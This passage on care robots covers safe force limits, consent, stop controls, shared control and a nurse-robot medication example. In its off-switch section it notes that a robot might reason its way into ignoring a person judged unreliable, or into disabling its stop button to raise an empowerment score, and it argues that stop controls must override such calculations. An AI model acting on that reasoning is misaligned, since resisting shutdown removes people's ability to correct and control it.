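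A safe limit in newtons also depends on the size of the contact, because a force that is harmless from a robot's flat palm can hurt someone when it comes from a fingertip. Behrens and colleagues used a round foam-faced probe 30 millimetres wide and a square aluminium one 14 millimetres across. At 35 newtons, the round probe applies about 5 newtons per square centimetre and the square one about 18.

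He and colleagues applied their rule to a simulated robot that touched, pushed and scrubbed a simulated patient with soft tissue and movable joints. They tested each control method in 140 runs. In the most successful method, a language model chose among scripted movements. It completed 102 runs (72.9%), but only 79 (56.4%) also kept the peak force under the limit. Every completed run touched the correct part of the body, so the other 23 fell short only because the robot pressed too hard.

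A second method, VoxPoser, plans movements from a three-dimensional map of where the hand should go. It pressed far more lightly, with a median peak force of 1.46 newtons, and all its completed runs passed the force check. But it completed only 27.9% of its runs, largely because it reached the skin and then failed to scrub or push. These results suggest that low force alone is a poor measure of whether a robot can wash someone.

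The language-model method's pass rate depends heavily on the choice of 0.35. It falls to 35.0% with a stricter factor of 0.20 and rises to 71.4% with 0.70. He and colleagues call 0.35 a representative conservative value and do not claim to have calibrated it. They calibrated the simulated body against pushes on a nursing manikin, which may not respond as human tissue does.

### People the limits may not protect

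Limits set at the onset of pain rely on pain coming well before injury. Behrens and colleagues confirmed that it does on arms and legs before they tested more vulnerable parts of the body. In a frail person, injury may come first. Thin skin can tear at a force that hardly hurts, and someone with nerve damage from diabetes may feel nothing.

Such people are largely missing from the measurements, for understandable ethical reasons. Han, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds*, tested 40 healthy men aged 20 to 29. They excluded anyone with diabetes, high blood pressure, stroke, musculoskeletal disease, an artificial joint or abnormal sensation, which would rule out many nursing home residents. The 90 volunteers in Park, Han and colleagues (2019), *Assessment of pressure pain thresholds in collisions with collaborative robots*, were also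 all men. Behrens and colleagues included women and found that pain thresholds differ between the sexes in some body regions, but they intended their limits for industrial workers.

None of these groups tried to set limits for children, and an ethics committee would be unlikely to approve a study that pressed on a four-year-old until the child felt pain. A designer could scale the adult figures down for a child's smaller body, but the scaling would be a guess.

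The kind of contact also differs. In the steady-pressing tests, the probe pushed straight into the body for a short time. A towel drags the skin sideways, which is how fragile skin often tears, and Lakshmipathy and colleagues' gloves could not separate sideways force from direct pressure. Mild pressure can also cause injuries such as pressure sores if it lasts long enough, so a robot that supported someone's heel for two hours could injure them with a force far below 35 newtons.

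The factor of 0.35 leaves some margin for all this, but nobody has measured whether it is enough for a 90-year-old woman who takes blood thinners. It would be safer to treat 35 newtons as the upper limit for accidental contact with a healthy adult's forearm and to plan for much less force in ordinary use.

### Impacts and falls

A blow differs from steady pressing because the force rises and falls before the controller can do much about it. Behrens and colleagues measured impacts separately, by swinging a weighted pendulum into volunteers a little faster each time until it hurt. They use a simple model in which body tissue behaves like a spring. The moving robot part has kinetic energy ½mv², where m is its mass and v its speed. The tissue absorbs this energy as it compresses by a distance x, storing ½kx², where k is its stiffness. Setting the two equal gives x = v√(m/k), and since the force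 in a spring is kx, the peak force is

F_peak ≈ v√(mk)

Suppose a robot arm with a moving mass of 4 kilograms hits tissue with a stiffness of 10,000 newtons per metre (both values are illustrative). At half a metre per second, the peak force is 0.5 × √(4 × 10,000) = 100 newtons. Halving the speed halves the force to 50 newtons, while halving the mass reduces it only to 71. A soft cover as stiff as the tissue halves the combined stiffness, which also reduces the force to 71 newtons, but only until the foam is fully compressed. Slowing down is therefore the most effective of the three measures, and its only drawback is that the robot takes longer to do its work.

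Behrens and colleagues call the model a considerable simplification, since real tissue stiffens as it compresses and absorbs some energy. The pain thresholds for impacts are uncertain too. *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety*, which tested 37 people at two places on the body, found that results varied considerably between studies because they used different contact conditions. The formula is good enough to compare two designs, but it cannot show that either is safe.

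A falling robot has much more energy than a moving arm. If a 30-kilogram humanoid, the weight of 1X's NEO, topples and its centre of mass drops 0.8 metres, the fall releases about 235 joules (mass times gravity times height, or 30 × 9.81 × 0.8). Behrens and colleagues' pendulum had a top speed of 1.25 metres per second, so at the heavier of their two test weights, 16.5 kilograms, it could deliver at most 13 joules, about an eighteenth of the energy of the fall.

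Padding lowers the force by giving the robot a longer distance in which to stop. If a person's body and the robot's cover compress by a total of 3 centimetres, stopping 235 joules takes an average force of 235 ÷ 0.03, or more than 7,800 newtons. Keeping the average to 100 newtons would take 2.35 metres of padding. These figures assume the worst case, where all the energy goes into one person. The floor or a chair will often absorb much of it, but even a tenth of the energy, stopped over the same 3 centimetres, means an average force of nearly 800 newtons.

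NEO's soft body and knitted suit can make a brush of its arm harmless, but the robot could still hurt someone by falling on them. An emergency stop may make a fall more likely, because a two-legged robot needs power to stay upright. Leven and colleagues' robot had a wheeled base, which is steadier than legs but needs level floors. Someone lying in bed can't step aside, so a legged robot should not stand where it could fall onto them.

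### Where people accept a robot's touch

People differ in where they will let a robot touch them. A robot reaching across someone's body to wipe their arm may also press on their belly and shoulder, and reducing the force in one place can increase it in another. *PrioriTouch* (Madan, Lin and colleagues, 2025) ranks the contacts to handle these conflicts. Its controller first satisfies the highest-ranked force limit, then uses any remaining freedom of movement to satisfy the next. Following the planned path is also ranked, so the robot can wipe less accurately to avoid hurting someone.

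The starting order comes from a survey of 98 adults, 49 of whom reported a disability. They marked on a map of 37 body regions where they would be comfortable with a helper robot's touch. They chose arms and hands most often, favoured the back for heavier support, and rarely chose the buttocks or genitals. Madan and colleagues combined the answers with Behrens and colleagues' pain-onset figures:

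comfort limit = 0.7 × pain-onset limit × sensitivity ratio

The sensitivity ratio is how often people chose a region divided by how often they chose the most popular region. If pain begins at 100 newtons in the most popular region, the limit there is 70 newtons, twice what He and colleagues would allow. For a region with the same pain onset that people chose half as often, the limit is 35 newtons.

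This gives the robot a reasonable starting point for arms and backs, but it only converts reluctance to be touched into a lower force. Someone who doesn't want a robot to touch her groin is unlikely to feel better because the touch is light. The participants also only imagined the touch, based on a sketch of a soft, inflated robot.

In the trial with a real robot, eight people without visible mobility limitations lay in bed while it wiped ground coffee off an arm and a leg. Seven preferred PrioriTouch to a simpler method that re-ranked contacts by how far they exceeded their limits. Both methods scored high for comfort, averaging 4.82 out of 5 for PrioriTouch and 4.65 for the simpler method. Scores for cleaning were lower, at 3.06 and 2.53. Madan and colleagues have not yet tested the system on people with mobility limitations, the group they built it for.

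The research covers the most private parts of the body least. An ethics board barred Lakshmipathy and colleagues from recording the chest and pelvis, and Behrens and colleagues left out the pectoral muscle for women. People who cannot wash themselves need help with these areas too. For now, the obvious approach is for a robot to wash the arms and legs at most and for a human to wash the rest, if the person being washed agrees to the robot at all.

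Leven and colleagues tested a more modest kind of touch with 24 healthy people aged 68 to 88, 21 of them women and none with cognitive impairment. Each participant walked a ten-metre path and back with the robot, twice in each of four arrangements, while an experimenter drove it by remote control from about two metres behind. The force figures come from the 16 participants with usable data.

| Arrangement | Median force | Average rating out of 10 |
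|---|---|---|
| Forearm resting on the robot's forearm | 14.3 N | 8.9 |
| No contact | 1.2 N (measurement error) | 8.6 |
| Hand holding the robot's wrist | 9.0 N | 8.5 |
| Linked arms | 5.9 N | 7.4 |

Linking arms involved the least force but was the least popular form of contact. Participants were often unsure where to put their own arm, and many only pretended to touch the robot. Resting a forearm on the robot involved more than twice the force but felt secure. Many participants also liked the robot's "bodily warmth", which was waste heat from its motors.

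Leven and colleagues conclude that older adults prefer gentle, stable touch to no contact. The overall ratings support this only weakly, since the highest-rated form of touch scored 0.3 points above walking without contact, and holding the wrist scored slightly below walking without contact. Answers to separate questions about trust favoured the two more popular forms of touch. Skin conductance responses, a sign of arousal, were slightly stronger with linked arms and a resting forearm than without contact, though the robot's warm surface may have affected the sensors. None of the participants needed help to walk, so the study can't show how someone who depended on the robot's arm to stay upright would feel.

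Trust can rise after very little contact. Du Pasquier and colleagues recruited 106 people aged 18 to 89 at the opening of a robotics centre and had their soft gripper sweep a towel along each person's arm three times. The share giving robots the highest trust rating rose from 21.3% to 39.6%. Every participant was touched by the soft gripper, so a rigid one might have raised trust as much. People who attend such an opening and volunteer to be touched by a robot may also be more favourable to robots than most people are.

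In feeding and cooking, much of the robot's care goes into avoiding contact. Wu and colleagues give their robot two kinds of rule. A fixed list of hard rules covers matters such as collisions and minimum distance from people. A language model adds softer preferences to suit the situation, such as not blocking the view of someone who is eating in front of the television. Before each movement, a filter changes the planned motion as little as it can to satisfy the hard rules, and it satisfies the soft ones where possible. (Who decides when the next bite comes is a matter of shared control.)

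In simulated homes, the robot followed all its rules 96.1% of the time when feeding someone who was watching television, but only 65.9% of the time during bed bathing. Giving it perfect information about the scene raised the bathing figure only to 73.5%, so better cameras alone would not close the gap. Wu and colleagues then tested feeding and meal preparation with five people per scenario, aged 20 to 26. In the shared-meal tests, participants rated the robot safer and its behaviour more appropriate with the rules than without them. For safety reasons, nobody tried the version without rules while the robot held a knife. The filter's guarantee also depends on perception, since a robot cannot keep its distance from a hand it has not detected.

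### Asking, warning and stopping

A touch can frighten someone who does not expect it, even if it stays under every force limit. In the walking study, the robot moved in front of the participant, held out its arm and said "Please put your arm on mine". It waited for the person to do so before announcing that they would set off. Because the participant made the contact, they could refuse by not touching the arm.

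A washing robot could similarly say which part of the body it is about to wash. For an arm, it could start only once the person has laid the arm on a rest, and stop whenever the arm leaves the rest. Agreeing to have an arm washed should not count as agreeing to have the chest washed, or to have the arm washed again tomorrow. A person with dementia may forget having agreed, so the robot may need to ask again halfway through. If someone can neither move nor speak reliably, a carer who knows their signs of distress has to be in the room.

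Pace affects how touch feels, and moving more slowly does not always make it kinder. Some of the walkers found the robot too slow when they weren't leaning on it, and some wanted to set its speed themselves. Lakshmipathy and colleagues ran their robot at a twentieth of the clinicians' speed. Their recordings averaged about 17 seconds, so a wipe of that length would take the robot more than five and a half minutes, a long time for someone to sit wet and undressed.

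The person also needs an easy way to say that something hurts. Madan and colleagues had 11 volunteers aged 21 to 28 compare describing the discomfort in words with giving the change in force they wanted in newtons. Ten preferred words. PrioriTouch turns a remark such as "my stomach hurts a bit" into a slightly lower force limit for the abdomen. But somebody in pain may only say "ow", without naming a body part. The robot should stop at any such sound and work out the meaning afterwards.

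Detecting a flinch is harder. Leven and colleagues filmed participants' faces to read their emotions automatically, but had to abandon the data because of uneven lighting, distance from the cameras and people looking down. Body movement is also ambiguous because people move so much while being washed. A robot that stops at every sudden movement will often stop unnecessarily, which is a nuisance, but one that misses a flinch will keep rubbing a sore arm. If the person is leaning on the robot, it should hold still and yield before it withdraws.

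After a complaint, PrioriTouch moves the arm to a safe position and tests new rankings in a simulated copy of the scene. This took 52 seconds on average, and later pauses fell to about 30 seconds. The robot resumes once the simulation has settled on a ranking. The published procedure does not include asking the person whether to continue.

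## Sharing control between the person and the robot

When a robot feeds someone, either the person or the robot could decide which piece of food comes next, how the fork picks it up and when the fork moves to the mouth. At one extreme, the person makes all these decisions and drives the robot's arm through every movement. At the other, the robot decides everything, including when it is time to eat.

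Full manual control of a robot arm takes a lot of effort. The arm can typically move and turn in at least six ways, but a joystick handles only two or three at once, so the user has to keep switching modes. One participant in *Is More Autonomy Always Better?* (Bhattacharjee, Gordon and colleagues, 2020), who had access to an arm with no autonomy, said he would need about 45 minutes to pick up one piece of fruit with it and get it to his mouth. The study's own robot, which planned its movements itself, took about a minute and a half.

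Handing work over to a robot can reduce a person's sense of agency, the feeling that they control their actions and the results. Several arrangements are meant to save effort without weakening that feeling too much. The person can name a goal and let the robot do the rest, or teach it a routine in advance. In shared control, the robot's movement depends on both the person's commands and the robot's plan. A company can also have a remote operator drive the robot, which saves the person effort without making the robot autonomous.

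### The sense of agency

In *Preserving Sense of Agency* (Yang, Patel and colleagues, 2025), 21 people imagined using four versions of the Stretch robot. The fully autonomous version did household tasks using its manufacturer's program and could start some without being told. Another version learned tasks from the user's demonstrations and then did them by itself. A professional remote operator drove the third version, and the user drove the fourth. Participants rated each version from 1 to 5 on six questions about matters such as control, predictability and responsibility.

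Yang and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the ratings:

rating = 3.365 − 0.865A − 1.996T + 0.980AT

A is 1 if the robot acts autonomously and 0 if not. T is 1 if a third party, meaning the manufacturer or a remote operator, programs or drives it. The last term applies only when both are true. A further term, for participants who said they trusted the third party, adds 1.250. Without that trust, the model gives these results:

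| Robot | Effect on rating | Predicted rating |
|---|---|---|
| Driven by the user | 0 | 3.37 |
| Programmed by the user | −0.865 | 2.50 |
| Fully autonomous | −0.865 − 1.996 + 0.980 = −1.881 | 1.48 |
| Driven by a remote operator | −1.996 | 1.37 |

The interaction is positive because the two losses overlap. Once a third party is in charge, people's sense of agency depends little on whether a program or a human moves the arm, and the ratings for those two robots did not differ significantly. If people fully trusted the remote operator, their rating of the operator's robot would rise to 2.62, about the same as for the robot the user programs.

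A robot that the user programs probably scores well because the user has already decided what it will do and can predict it. One participant liked being able to "teach it and test it". But the description of this robot also included an option for a dissatisfied user to take over with a controller, while the description of the fully autonomous robot did not. That option may explain some of the one-point gap between them.

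Preferences also depended on the task. For watering plants and fetching the mail, participants mostly favoured the fully autonomous robot or the one they had programmed. For fetching medicine or making a snack for a child with allergies, most wanted to drive the robot themselves and ranked the fully autonomous one last. Even for the simple chores, over a third raised security or trust concerns about remote operators, including what an operator might see.

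The sample is a poor guide to what people in care would say. All 21 participants were aged 18 to 34, 18 were women, and all but one had some college education. They were recruited from an American university, had little experience of robots, and rated descriptions without using any of the four. The survey also measured the agency of the robot's user, who may not be the person cared for. In one scenario, the robot played board games with the participant's ill mother while the participant was out of town. Participants most often chose to drive the robot themselves, which would make them the remote operator from the mother's point of view.

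In *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025) had 24 participants use a joystick to guide a real robot arm towards objects, while the robot did anywhere from none to all of the steering. As the robot's share rose, the arm took shorter paths and participants felt less in control. But in some trials with a high robot share, the paths were nearly ideal and participants still rated their sense of control above neutral.

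Collier and colleagues then gave participants a dial to set the robot's share of control. It started at 50%, and in two-thirds of the trials participants did not change it during the task. The researchers suspect that using the dial took too much attention and that the starting value influenced people. A designer who offers adjustable autonomy should therefore expect many users to keep the default. More than half of these participants were aged 18 to 24, and the researchers warn that the findings do not apply directly to disabled users.

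### What disabled and older users prefer

Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested a robot arm that fed fruit to ten people with mobility impairments, most of whom had quadriplegia. In the low-autonomy version, the person chose how the fork should skewer the food, how it should approach the mouth and when. Three other versions each automated one of these decisions. Eight more people watched videos of an actor using the robot.

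Neither group showed a statistically significant preference between levels of autonomy. Participants found the low-autonomy version more work than the fully autonomous robot they had used earlier, and automating a single decision did not noticeably reduce the effort. The study had too few people to show that the versions were equally good, but its results count against assuming that users will prefer each extra piece of automation. Even the low-autonomy robot carried out the movements itself, so the study provides little evidence about manual driving.

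Participants were fairly tolerant of mistakes and would accept, on average, errors in about 30% of attempts to pick up food and 25% of attempts to deliver it. Those with more severe impairments gave the robot higher ratings. One of them wanted to give a single command and have the robot "decide everything else", except its speed, which he wanted to set himself. His preference is consistent with a feminist account of autonomy, described in *Autonomy for Older Adult-Agent Interaction* (An, 2025), in which people can exercise autonomy by delegating a task to someone who carries out their decision.

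Other users have accepted extra work to keep control. Collier and colleagues describe an earlier three-week study of people with spinal cord injuries, in which full autonomy took much less effort but average satisfaction was higher by the end with manual control. *Cyber Human Interaction* (2022), apparently discussing the same study, adds that satisfaction hardly depended on performance when users drove the arm themselves but fell sharply when the autonomous robot made errors. People may forgive their own mistakes more readily than the robot's.

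In *Beyond Cybathlon* (2026), by contrast, tasks that mixed autonomy with manual control of a four-legged robot felt less mentally demanding than fully manual tasks, even though two of the mixed tasks required precise handling. The tasks themselves differed, so autonomy may not explain the whole difference.

The most useful later study is *Lessons Learned from Designing and Evaluating a Robot-assisted Feeding System* (Nanavati, Gordon and colleagues), because disabled people used its robot to eat whole meals outside a laboratory. Two men with quadriplegia helped to design the system, and one of them later ate ten meals with it over five days at home. The user could pause the robot at any time, send it back, choose another action or drive it directly.

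He needed all of these options. In some lighting the robot detected his face so unreliably that he did not want it approaching his eyes on its own. Steering the arm to his mouth manually took many separate movements, so he adjusted its resting position until one button, which rotated a single joint, brought the fork to his mouth. The robot delivered at least 80% of bites autonomously in six of the ten meals and picked up at least 80% autonomously in five.

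He didn't want to control everything. When the researchers showed him how the software represented obstacles around him, he told them to automate that part. Control seems to matter most for things a person has opinions about, such as which bite comes next and how fast the fork approaches. Nanavati and colleagues also compared the robot with human caregivers, the alternative most of these users have. In their separate study of six people eating on a university campus, participants rated the robot above their caregivers for control and independence, though a median bite took between 1 and nearly 2½ minutes.

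Older adults have tested fewer robots of this kind, but studies of conversational systems have had broadly similar findings. In one study, many older people preferred systems that act only when asked. Some liked exercise reminders as long as they could turn them off, and others wanted to be able to power down the whole system. People can also exercise control by choosing settings in advance. *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (2026) describes a method for people with paralysis to specify in ordinary language a robot's speed, its distance from them and how often it notifies them.

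### Inferring the goal

Many shared-control systems must infer what a person is trying to reach so that they can help before the movement is finished. Suppose a cup and a pill bottle stand on a table, and the robot has no reason to think the person is more likely to want one than the other, so each has a prior probability of 0.5. The person pushes the joystick somewhat towards the cup. The designers estimate that people push this way 60% of the time when they want the cup and 20% when they want the pill bottle.

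Bayes' rule multiplies each prior by the probability of the push given that goal, then divides by the total:

P(cup | push) = (0.6 × 0.5) ÷ (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.30 ÷ 0.40 = 0.75

If the designers have set a threshold of 0.8, the robot should not help yet. It asks, "The cup?" If the person doesn't answer but makes a similar push again, 0.75 becomes the new prior for the cup and 0.25 for the pill bottle:

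P(cup | both pushes) = (0.6 × 0.75) ÷ (0.6 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.25) = 0.45 ÷ 0.50 = 0.90

The robot starts to help move the arm towards the cup once it is confident enough that the person wants it. How confident it must be should depend on the harm a mistake could do. Fetching an unwanted cup wastes a minute, while handing over the wrong medicine could injure someone, so a robot might always ask before picking up a pill bottle.

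The calculation assumes that each push is independent evidence. A controller that reads the joystick 20 times a second gets five readings from a quarter-second push. If it treats them as independent, each reading triples the odds on the cup, and the probability rises above 0.99. The robot could then mistake a single muscle spasm for a firm decision. A person who changes her mind also has to cancel the old evidence before the robot's estimate shifts to her new choice. *Shared Autonomy Assisted by Impedance-Driven Anisotropic Guidance Field* (2026) includes a sensible test of how a system handles such changes, in which participants keep switching between objects on a desk as a hesitant user might.

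The list of possible goals may also be incomplete. If the person wants a phone next to the cup, but the software considers only the cup and the pill bottle, further pushes will make the robot more confident in the wrong goal. A "something else" category would let it stay unsure.

Showing people the robot's guess about what they intend gives them a chance to correct it. In *What Is My Robot Thinking?* (2026), 25 people recruited on a university campus used several interfaces to shelve and sort objects with a robot. For each task, 12% preferred one of the two interfaces that gave no feedback, and the rest preferred visual or spoken feedback about the robot's guess.

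A robot that waits until it is confident of the person's goal gives no help early in the movement, when a tired person may need it. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (2017) compares this approach with one that helps from the start. In the second approach, the robot averages over the possible goals and picks the movement that is expected to leave the least work. If the cup and the pill bottle are both on a high shelf, it can raise the arm towards the shelf while the person is still deciding.

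### Blending the commands

Once the robot has a goal, it can combine its command with the person's. The usual formula is:

executed command = α × robot's command + (1 − α) × person's command

Here α is the robot's share of control, from 0 (the person has full control) to 1 (the robot does). When α is 0.5 and the two commands are equally strong, commands at right angles move the arm at 45 degrees to what the person asked for, and opposite commands cancel, so the arm stops. Larger angles of disagreement went with lower ratings, so Collier and colleagues suggest using this angle to estimate loss of agency while the robot is running.

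Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SAPS*, compared three ways of setting α when a person corrects a learned robot controller. The simplest gives the person and the robot half each. Another gives the person full control whenever they touch the joystick. The third changes the robot's share according to the angle θ between the two commands:

α = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−6 cos θ))

The robot gets 99.8% of the control when its command and the person's point the same way, 50% when they are at right angles, and 0.2% when they are opposite. At 60 degrees the robot still has 95%, so someone trying to steer a little to one side would barely affect the arm.

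The main study had 14 able-bodied participants aged 18 to 37. Thirteen used a real robot arm, which they watched through a webcam, to stack cups and take a pen out of a cup. The robot alone succeeded in 8.3% of trials and people alone in 34.5%. With shared control, success rose to 64.3% for equal shares, 67.2% for the angle formula and 77.4% for full takeover. People actively steered less than half the time. In simulation, equal shares did no better than manual control, probably because one task required a long movement against the robot's plan.

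Takeover was also the participants' most frequent first choice with the real arm, which suggests that people may care more about the robot giving way when they intervene than about how cleverly it blends commands. Takeover also avoids a risk of blending that Zhou and colleagues acknowledge. If a person steers right around a glass while the robot steers left, the blended command can send the arm straight into it. Fixed safety limits like Wu and colleagues', such as keeping an arm holding a knife at least 10 centimetres from anyone, therefore have to apply to the blended command as well as to the robot's own plan.

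Zhou and colleagues also tested their system at home with a 40-year-old man who had lived with quadriplegia for 20 years. He moved large joysticks with his shoulders. Shared control cut his times with the real arm by 15.5% without changing his success rate, but he found it harder work than manual control, which he ranked first. He was an expert at driving robot arms, had received no training in shared control, and didn't know which method was active. Any of these could explain his preference, or he may have liked an arm that did only what he told it to do.

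When the user lets go, Zhou and colleagues' robot carries on with its own plan, whereas Collier and colleagues' arm moves only while the joystick is in use. Carrying on suits someone who tires quickly, but the robot should stop if the user has let go because she is frightened or has slumped in her chair.

### Keeping options within reach

Du and colleagues (2020) propose in *AvE* that a robot can help without guessing the person's goal. The robot tries to increase the person's empowerment, a measure of how much their actions can affect what happens next. Formally, empowerment is the largest amount of information that the person's choice of actions could carry about the resulting state of the world. If each action reliably leads to a known result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different outcomes the person can bring about.

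Suppose a man in a wheelchair can reach a cup, a phone, a book and a light switch. These four possible outcomes give him log₂ 4 = 2 bits of empowerment. If someone leaves a chair in front of the book and the light switch, he can reach only the other two objects, and his empowerment falls to log₂ 2 = 1 bit. A robot that maximises his empowerment moves the chair without needing to know whether he wants to read.

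The measure also accounts for unreliable control. If he has two buttons but a tremor makes him hit the wrong one a quarter of the time, his empowerment drops from 1 bit to about 0.19 bits. Bigger buttons may then help him more than additional ones.

Du and colleagues tested the idea in simulation, including a game in which people steered a lunar lander with the computer's help. Empowerment is difficult to calculate exactly when there are many possible movements, so they used an approximation. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers and colleagues, 2024) presents a version that scales to more complex simulated tasks. Neither paper shows that the method works for a disabled person with a real robot at home.

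Empowerment counts outcomes regardless of their value. Four unwanted magazines within reach score higher than a glass of water and a telephone, and access to a hot stove adds an outcome just as access to a book does. The measure can also steer a robot away from helping someone finish what they are doing. A woman on her way to bed can reach more rooms from the hallway than from bed, so a robot designed only to maximize her options might keep her in the hallway.

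A robot may also count an option as available to a person with dementia who doesn't remember that it exists. Most homes have more than one person, and in *When Empowerment Disempowers* (2025), Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner found in simulated grid worlds that a robot that increased one person's influence could reduce another's. Empowerment may be most useful as a check on a robot that already has a task. For example, before putting a wheelchair away to tidy the room, the robot could check whether this would leave the wheelchair user stuck in bed.

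The measure also gives no special protection to a stop button. If stopping the robot counts as a fifth outcome, the button raises empowerment from 2 bits to 2.32. A robot might raise it more by disabling the button and opening up two new outcomes.

### Why a robot might accept being stopped

*The Off-Switch Game* by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2017) argues more directly for letting a person stop the robot. The paper considers a robot that is designed to do what is best for a person but is unsure what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person stop it.

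In an example with illustrative numbers, a feeding robot has the next bite ready and estimates an 80% chance that the person wants it and a 20% chance that she is about to cough. The bite is worth 10 points if she wants it, but the fork would do 20 points of harm if she is about to cough. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot lets her decide and she chooses correctly, she accepts the bite when she wants it and otherwise stops the robot, for an expected value of 0.8 × 10 = 8. Based on the robot's estimates, her ability to stop it adds 4 points over acting at once.

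More generally, if U is the unknown value of the action to the person, then:

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

The left side is the value of letting a person who knows U decide, and the right side is the best the robot can do by deciding alone. Accepting her decision therefore never lowers the expected value, and raises it if she might know something that would change the robot's decision.

One weakness is that if the robot is 100% sure she wants the bite, it assigns no value to letting her refuse, even if it is wrong. Zhou and colleagues note a practical version of this problem. Their blended system can fail when the learned controller is confident but wrong.

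The argument also assumes that the person makes good decisions about stopping. Suppose she makes the wrong choice with probability e, whether the bite is good or bad. Letting her decide is then worth 0.8 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.2 × 20 × e, or 8 − 12e. This falls below 4 when e is greater than one third. A robot that believes she chooses wrongly more often than that would calculate that it should ignore her. People with dementia are the most likely to be judged unreliable in this way, and they may also be the least able to object in any other way. (Whether anyone may overrule a refusal for the person's own good is a separate question of paternalism.)

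Finally, the theorem applies to robots that aim at the person's good and calculate expected values. A controller trained to imitate demonstrations may do neither, and a robot built to maximise its maker's subscription income would have different reasons to resist being switched off. Building uncertainty about what people want into a care robot's planning is a good idea, but the stop control should work regardless of what the planning software calculates.

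### Stop controls for a weak or confused person

A stop control has to suit the person's body and the task. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' voice interface required users to say "Alexa", then "ask the robot to", and then the command. This is tolerable for ordering a piece of apple but takes far too long for stopping a fork. Nanavati and colleagues found that people who used their voice or a mouth joystick could not operate the robot while talking or chewing, so neither can be the only way to stop a feeding robot.

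| Difficulty | Stop control likely to fail | Better arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Weak hands | Small switch on the robot's body | Large, light switch beside the hand or head, moved with the person between bed and chair |
| Full mouth or unclear speech | Voice command alone | A switch as well, with any cry or cough also stopping the robot |
| Spasms | Control that keeps the robot running while squeezed | Switch that stops the robot both when released and when squeezed hard |
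| Fatigue | Button that was easy to press at the start | Robot that pauses regularly and continues only after a response |
| Confusion or memory loss | Any button the person has to remember | Robot that continues only on a clear invitation and stops if the person turns away or pushes, with a carer present |

Under the last arrangement, a robot caring for someone who is confused stays still by default. A feeding robot might approach only when the person faces it and opens her mouth, and back away when she closes her mouth. This is imperfect because people also open their mouths to yawn or speak. If the carer cannot tell what the person's signals mean, the robot should not feed her.

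The robot should require less evidence to stop than to start. The muscle-sensing sleeves in *Bimanual High-Density EMG Control for In-Home Mobile Manipulation by Users with Quadriplegia* (Yang, Hodgson and colleagues, 2026) let a man with quadriplegia control a robot through faint signals in his paralysed forearms. To prevent accidental movement, the software ignores signals below 75% confidence and waits until at least 6 of 11 consecutive readings agree, which takes between roughly a quarter of a second and just under half a second. Those conditions are sensible for starting a movement, but a designer should accept a weaker signal for stopping and tolerate more unintended stops.

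False alarms that stop a robot usually do little harm. In *Active Robot-Assisted Feeding with a General-Purpose Mobile Manipulator* (2019), eight people with motor impairments used a feeding robot for 100 attempts. The only failure happened when someone accidentally pressed the stop button and lost one bite. If a feeding robot doesn't stop when it should, the fork could hit the person's face.

A stop control also needs to work when part of the system breaks. Nanavati and colleagues connected an ordinary accessibility switch to the robot's computer and placed it within the user's reach. A separate program checks 60 times a second that the switch and the force sensor are still connected. If the robot receives no all-clear message for half a second, it stops, so a loose cable or crashed program also stops it. An arm moving at 10 centimetres a second would still travel 5 centimetres in that half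 second, so the robot also has to move slowly near the face.

The person should be able to stop the robot with one action, without a confirmation screen or a question about the reason. The robot should then stay still, without letting go of anything it is supporting, until someone deliberately restarts it. Pressing the stop button a second time should never restart the robot, because a frightened person may press it repeatedly. Relatives and remote operators should also be able to stop the robot, but not to disable the person's own control.

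The team should test the stop control with the person who will use it, in bed and in the chair, with a full mouth and at the end of a tiring day. If all 20 of 20 test stops succeed, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 14%, at the 95% confidence level. Someone who can stop the robot only when rested and alert needs another person in the room while it works.

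## Reminding, persuading and overriding

Reminders are among a care robot's most common tasks, and they can gradually turn into pressure. A person who can stop a robot's arm may still have no way to stop it from asking about their medication. Paternalism means overruling or steering someone for their own good without their agreement, and a robot can do that without touching anyone.

Arthur is an invented case. He is 81, widowed and mentally sharp, and lives alone with a robot that his son bought. He has heart failure and takes a water tablet every morning, which makes his kidneys remove fluid that would otherwise collect in his legs and lungs. The tablet also sends him to the toilet repeatedly for several hours. On Thursday he has a bowls match at ten, so when the robot tells him at eight that the tablet is due, he says no. Missing one dose will probably do him little harm, but after several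 missed days he could struggle to breathe and end up in hospital.

### A ladder of influence

The robot has seven possible responses, and each broadly takes more of the decision away from Arthur than the one before.

| Step | What the robot might do | What would justify it |
|---|---|---|
| Inform | Say that the tablet is due and what it is for | He would want to know and has not just heard it |
| Suggest | Ask if he would rather take it after the match | The option serves his own plans |
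| Remind | Mention it again at a time he chose | He may have forgotten, and he has accepted reminders |
| Persuade | Tell him that his weight is up two kilograms since Monday, which may be fluid | The risk is real and growing, and the reason is true |
| Tell a carer | Message the person he has chosen | He agreed to this beforehand, or he cannot make the decision and faces serious harm |
| Decline to help | Refuse to fetch another tablet when he has already had today's | The action itself would do serious harm |
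| Physically prevent | Block his way or lock a door | Grave danger is immediate, he cannot judge it or others are at risk, and nothing milder would work |

Six considerations determine how far the robot may go from reminding towards overriding. Severity and likelihood should be weighed together, because a robot could cite some terrible but remote consequence for almost any medicine. Reversibility matters because Arthur can't take back a double dose of a blood thinner, whereas after a missed tablet he can take the next day's as usual. Risk to others changes the justification for intervening. If Arthur leaves the gas on in a block of flats, stopping him isn't paternalism, because it protects the neighbours.

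The remaining two are his capacity to make this particular decision and any instructions he gave earlier. Adding all six into one score would be a mistake. A competent adult may generally refuse treatment even when refusing endangers his life, so a severe risk to only Arthur can justify telling him more, or sooner, but never force.

Telling a carer brings in a human who can use judgement, which is often what the situation needs. But it is a bigger step than it looks, because Arthur's son cannot forget what he has learned.

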